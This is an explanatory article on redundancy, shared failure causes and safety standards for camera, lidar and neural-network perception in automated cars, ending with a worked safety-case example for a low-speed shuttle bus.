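### NVIDIA's driving network and safety stack

NVIDIA supplies its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car. Most of the driving is done by an end-to-end network, which learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, without separate hand-designed stages for detecting objects and planning a path. A conventional "safety stack" runs in parallel and is meant to keep the car within safe limits.

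The two stacks work by different principles, so they will probably make some different errors. A network might plan a strange path in an unfamiliar situation, and a simple rule about distances could reject it. But that rule only works for objects the safety stack has detected. Self Driving Cars 360 describes the safety layer as rule-based and lists perception of the surroundings among its functions. If that perception uses the same cameras, or networks trained on the same images, both stacks can miss the same pedestrian.

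NVIDIA does not specify in its announcements how much sensor data, computing hardware and training data the stacks share. A version for the new S-Class, intended for Level 4 robotaxis, adds protection against hardware failures. It has redundant computers and combines cameras, radar and lidar, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*.

The CLA received five stars from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, partly for its active safety features, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites assessments by outside experts. The public evidence does not address independence, however. A good rating for the whole car does not show how often the safety stack recognises a danger the network has missed.

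NVIDIA does not explain in detail how the car settles a conflict. The safety stack presumably overrides the network when a planned path breaks a limit. *SafetyNet* (2021), a research system with a similar arrangement, used a fallback layer to check each path from a learned planner and replace it if, for example, it left the road or collided with another road user's predicted position. In simulation, this cut collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Such a check cannot protect a pedestrian whom perception has missed, because that pedestrian has no predicted position.

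More channels give the system more ways to settle a conflict. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several arrangements and reports that its three-channel version was safer than all the two-channel ones. The three-channel version also kept the car driving more of the time, because it could switch to another capable channel and use the emergency manoeuvre only as a last resort.

Engineers can't easily make the usual table of joint misses for a driving network that outputs no list of objects. They could instead replay recordings of dangerous situations and count how often the network plans an unsafe path, how often the safety stack fails to reject an unsafe path, and how often both happen at once.

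### The case for cameras alone or early fusion

Some engineers would rather improve one camera-based system than add other sensors. Cameras are cheap and light, they record colour and fine detail, and road signs and traffic lights were designed for human eyes. The same money may also buy a larger fleet if the cars carry only cameras, and a larger fleet could collect more training data. Mobileye's test cars can drive using only cameras, although Mobileye does not consider cameras alone sufficient for a driverless car.

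Redundancy has drawbacks besides the price of the sensors. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the most robust option but notes that it adds weight and that the voting and handover logic, which a single-channel system does not need, can introduce failures.

Whether adding a second sensor to a camera is worth the cost depends on how many of the camera's misses it shares. If it misses half of the objects the camera misses, it only halves the number of missed objects, and a better camera network might achieve the same. If it misses a hundredth of them, a camera network would have to become a hundred times more reliable to match this. A camera-only car must also cope with darkness, glare and fog using one type of sensor. Its developers have to show a very low failure rate directly, because they can't divide the task between different sensors.

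Early fusion has a different advantage. It can combine evidence that is too weak for either sensor alone. Suppose that one patch of road in 100 contains a pedestrian. A blurred shape in the camera image is 20 times as likely if someone is there, and so is a faint cluster of lidar points. With only one of these signs, the probability of a pedestrian is about 17%. With both, it is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 20 \times 20}{0.01 \times 20 \times 20 + 0.99} \approx 80\%,$$

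assuming that the two signs are independent once it is known whether someone is there. Two separate versions with a threshold of 50% would both discard the pedestrian, while a network that fuses the data could report them.

Separate versions can recover part of this advantage by passing on weak detections along with confidence scores. But they usually pass on less detail than the raw data contain, so early fusion may still be more accurate.

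A car can also use both approaches. In BMW's system, one channel fuses all the sensors and normally drives the car. Three single-sensor channels check it, and if at least two of them detect that a safety limit has been broken, the car switches to a safe fallback path. The fused channel provides accuracy and comfort, and engineers can measure the joint failures of the single-sensor channels. The fused channel uses the same sensors as the other three, so it is not an independent fourth version.

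### Causes that cross sensor types

Possenti and colleagues argue that fusion software is often designed on the assumption that faults in different sensors are independent. This is reasonable when the sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working, but less so for faults in timing, calibration and the sensors' internal software, which corrupt the data before fusion begins.

Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection software can replace the current camera or lidar frame with one up to 0.8 seconds old. If only the camera is delayed, the two channels report different positions for an approaching car, and a comparison monitor can raise an alarm. But if a shared clock or data link delays both channels by the same amount, both report the same wrong position. The vehicle can detect this error only by checking the age of the data against a separate clock.

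A stream can also freeze, with the software repeating the last good frame, in which the road may look clear and every object plausible. Two networks that receive this frame will both work normally and miss a pedestrian who has stepped out since the frame was captured. Checking that frames keep changing and arrive in order is a better defence than adding a third network on the same data link.

Faults can also combine. A small crack in a lens, for example, may let in moisture that condenses when the weather changes. Possenti and colleagues derived most of these combinations by reasoning from single faults, so their list shows which combinations to test but not how often they occur. The software has 94 fault routines but processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, so an engineer has to schedule matching faults in several streams to imitate a shared cause.

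The driving situation can be a shared cause of failure even when every sensor works properly. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a stopped car sticks out into the lane. All three channels detect it later when the automated car drives faster, partly because each needs repeated measurements before it reports an object. The higher speed also lengthens the braking distance. Requiring fewer measurements would cause more false braking, so Werling and colleagues instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

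Finding such causes requires well-planned tests. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped car. Changing one factor at a time in 100 runs did not reveal that the car's angle mattered, because those runs varied the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values took 96 runs and revealed the effect. Werling and colleagues also recommend keeping a weak factor in the model if it affects several channels, since its effect on joint failures may be large.

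Training can also cause perception systems that use different sensors to make the same mistakes. Engineers sometimes use lidar detections to label camera images automatically. If the lidar software misses people lying on the road, those people go unlabeled in the camera images, and the camera network learns to miss them too.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers dangers from faults in a car's electronics and software. It assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, how well people can control it and how badly it could injure someone. Werling et al. and Possenti et al. use the 2018 edition.

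The standard gives credit for redundancy through a rule called decomposition. Engineers may, for example, meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements that each follow the less demanding rules of ASIL B. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Engineers check independence by analysing dependent failures. They look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or software library, and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes the other fail.

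A trained network has trouble meeting the second condition. A backup computer meets its requirement as long as it isn't broken, but if the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, a perception channel misses some pedestrians even when everything works as designed. BMW therefore kept the original integrity level for every channel, although the vote already protected the car against an error in any single channel.

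The integrity level also cannot replace a measured miss rate. In BMW's example of the partly blocked lane, the requirement received ASIL B, and the risk budget allowed the system to fail in only one of 2 million encounters.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It requires engineers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and to keep monitoring the cars after release. For Level 3 and above, it suggests dividing the whole car's risk target among its components. Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do this. Engineers need a figure for how often components fail together to make that division.

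A cracked lens falls under ISO 26262 and fog on an intact lens falls under ISO 21448, but condensation inside a cracked lens involves both. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may leave such cases to the other.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adds guidance for machine learning. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The document describes properties that engineers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, but ISO notes that it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The abstract of ISO's draft also mentions architectural measures to control failures, which can include redundancy. According to Werling and colleagues, the document assumes that someone has already divided the car's risk target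 into error rates for the AI components. It also recommends the same methods for every integrity level.

By contrast, UL 4600, the American standard that the freight-train researchers turned to, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design or a maximum failure rate. A developer may rely on redundant networks but must support the claim that their shared failures are rare enough. The standard reached its third edition in 2023.

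None of the four documents sets a maximum failure correlation for trained networks. Werling and colleagues suggest that a future standard could allow decomposition based on a numerical analysis of both software faults and perception errors. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind such an analysis.

### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose that a shuttle bus is to drive through a pedestrian zone at 10 km/h, with an attendant who can stop it. One network processes camera images and another processes lidar data, and the bus brakes if either reports a person in its path. Engineers test both on the same 20,000 recorded encounters, none of them used for training, and count each encounter once:

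| | Encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Upper 95% limit on joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night | 2,000 | 30 | 40 | 6 | 0.59% |
| All other conditions | 18,000 | 70 | 80 | 4 | 0.051% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 | 120 | 10 | 0.085% |

The engineers want to claim that the bus misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, or 0.1%. The total would support this, but the results for rain at night do not. They therefore restrict the bus to other conditions and write:

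| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Except in rain at night, the system misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in the bus's path. |
| Evidence for the camera version | It missed 70 of 18,000 pedestrians, or 0.39%. |
| Evidence for the lidar version | It missed 80 of 18,000 pedestrians, or 0.44%. |
| Evidence on shared failures | Both versions missed 4 pedestrians, compared with 0.3 expected if their failures were independent. The claim uses the measured joint misses and does not assume independence. Separate tests covered delayed and frozen data in both channels. |
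| Residual doubt | The recordings may lack some types of pedestrian, and the labels may omit people whom both versions missed. Rain may also start during a night journey. |
| Checks after retraining | Count each version's misses, the joint misses and the false alarms again, separately for each condition. Check whether the versions now share data or labels. |

Because the engineers chose the restriction after seeing the results, they should confirm the claim on new recordings. Another 3,000 encounters without a joint miss would be enough. If someone steps into the bus's path once an hour, the claim would still allow one missed pedestrian in about 1,000 hours, a rate that is defensible only at low speed and with an attendant on board.

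At the upper limits in the table, the average joint miss rate stays below 0.1% as long as no more than about 9% of encounters happen in rain at night. The operator can compare that 9% with weather records and with how quickly the bus leaves service when rain begins.

If the engineers retrain only the camera network, they do not have to repeat the whole joint test, because the lidar version still misses the same 80 pedestrians and any joint miss must be among them. The claim still holds if the new camera network misses no more than 10 of the 80. The engineers still need all the recordings to measure the camera network's own misses and false alarms. If they add those 80 encounters to the training data, the network may learn them, so they would need to test it on new encounters that the lidar version misses.
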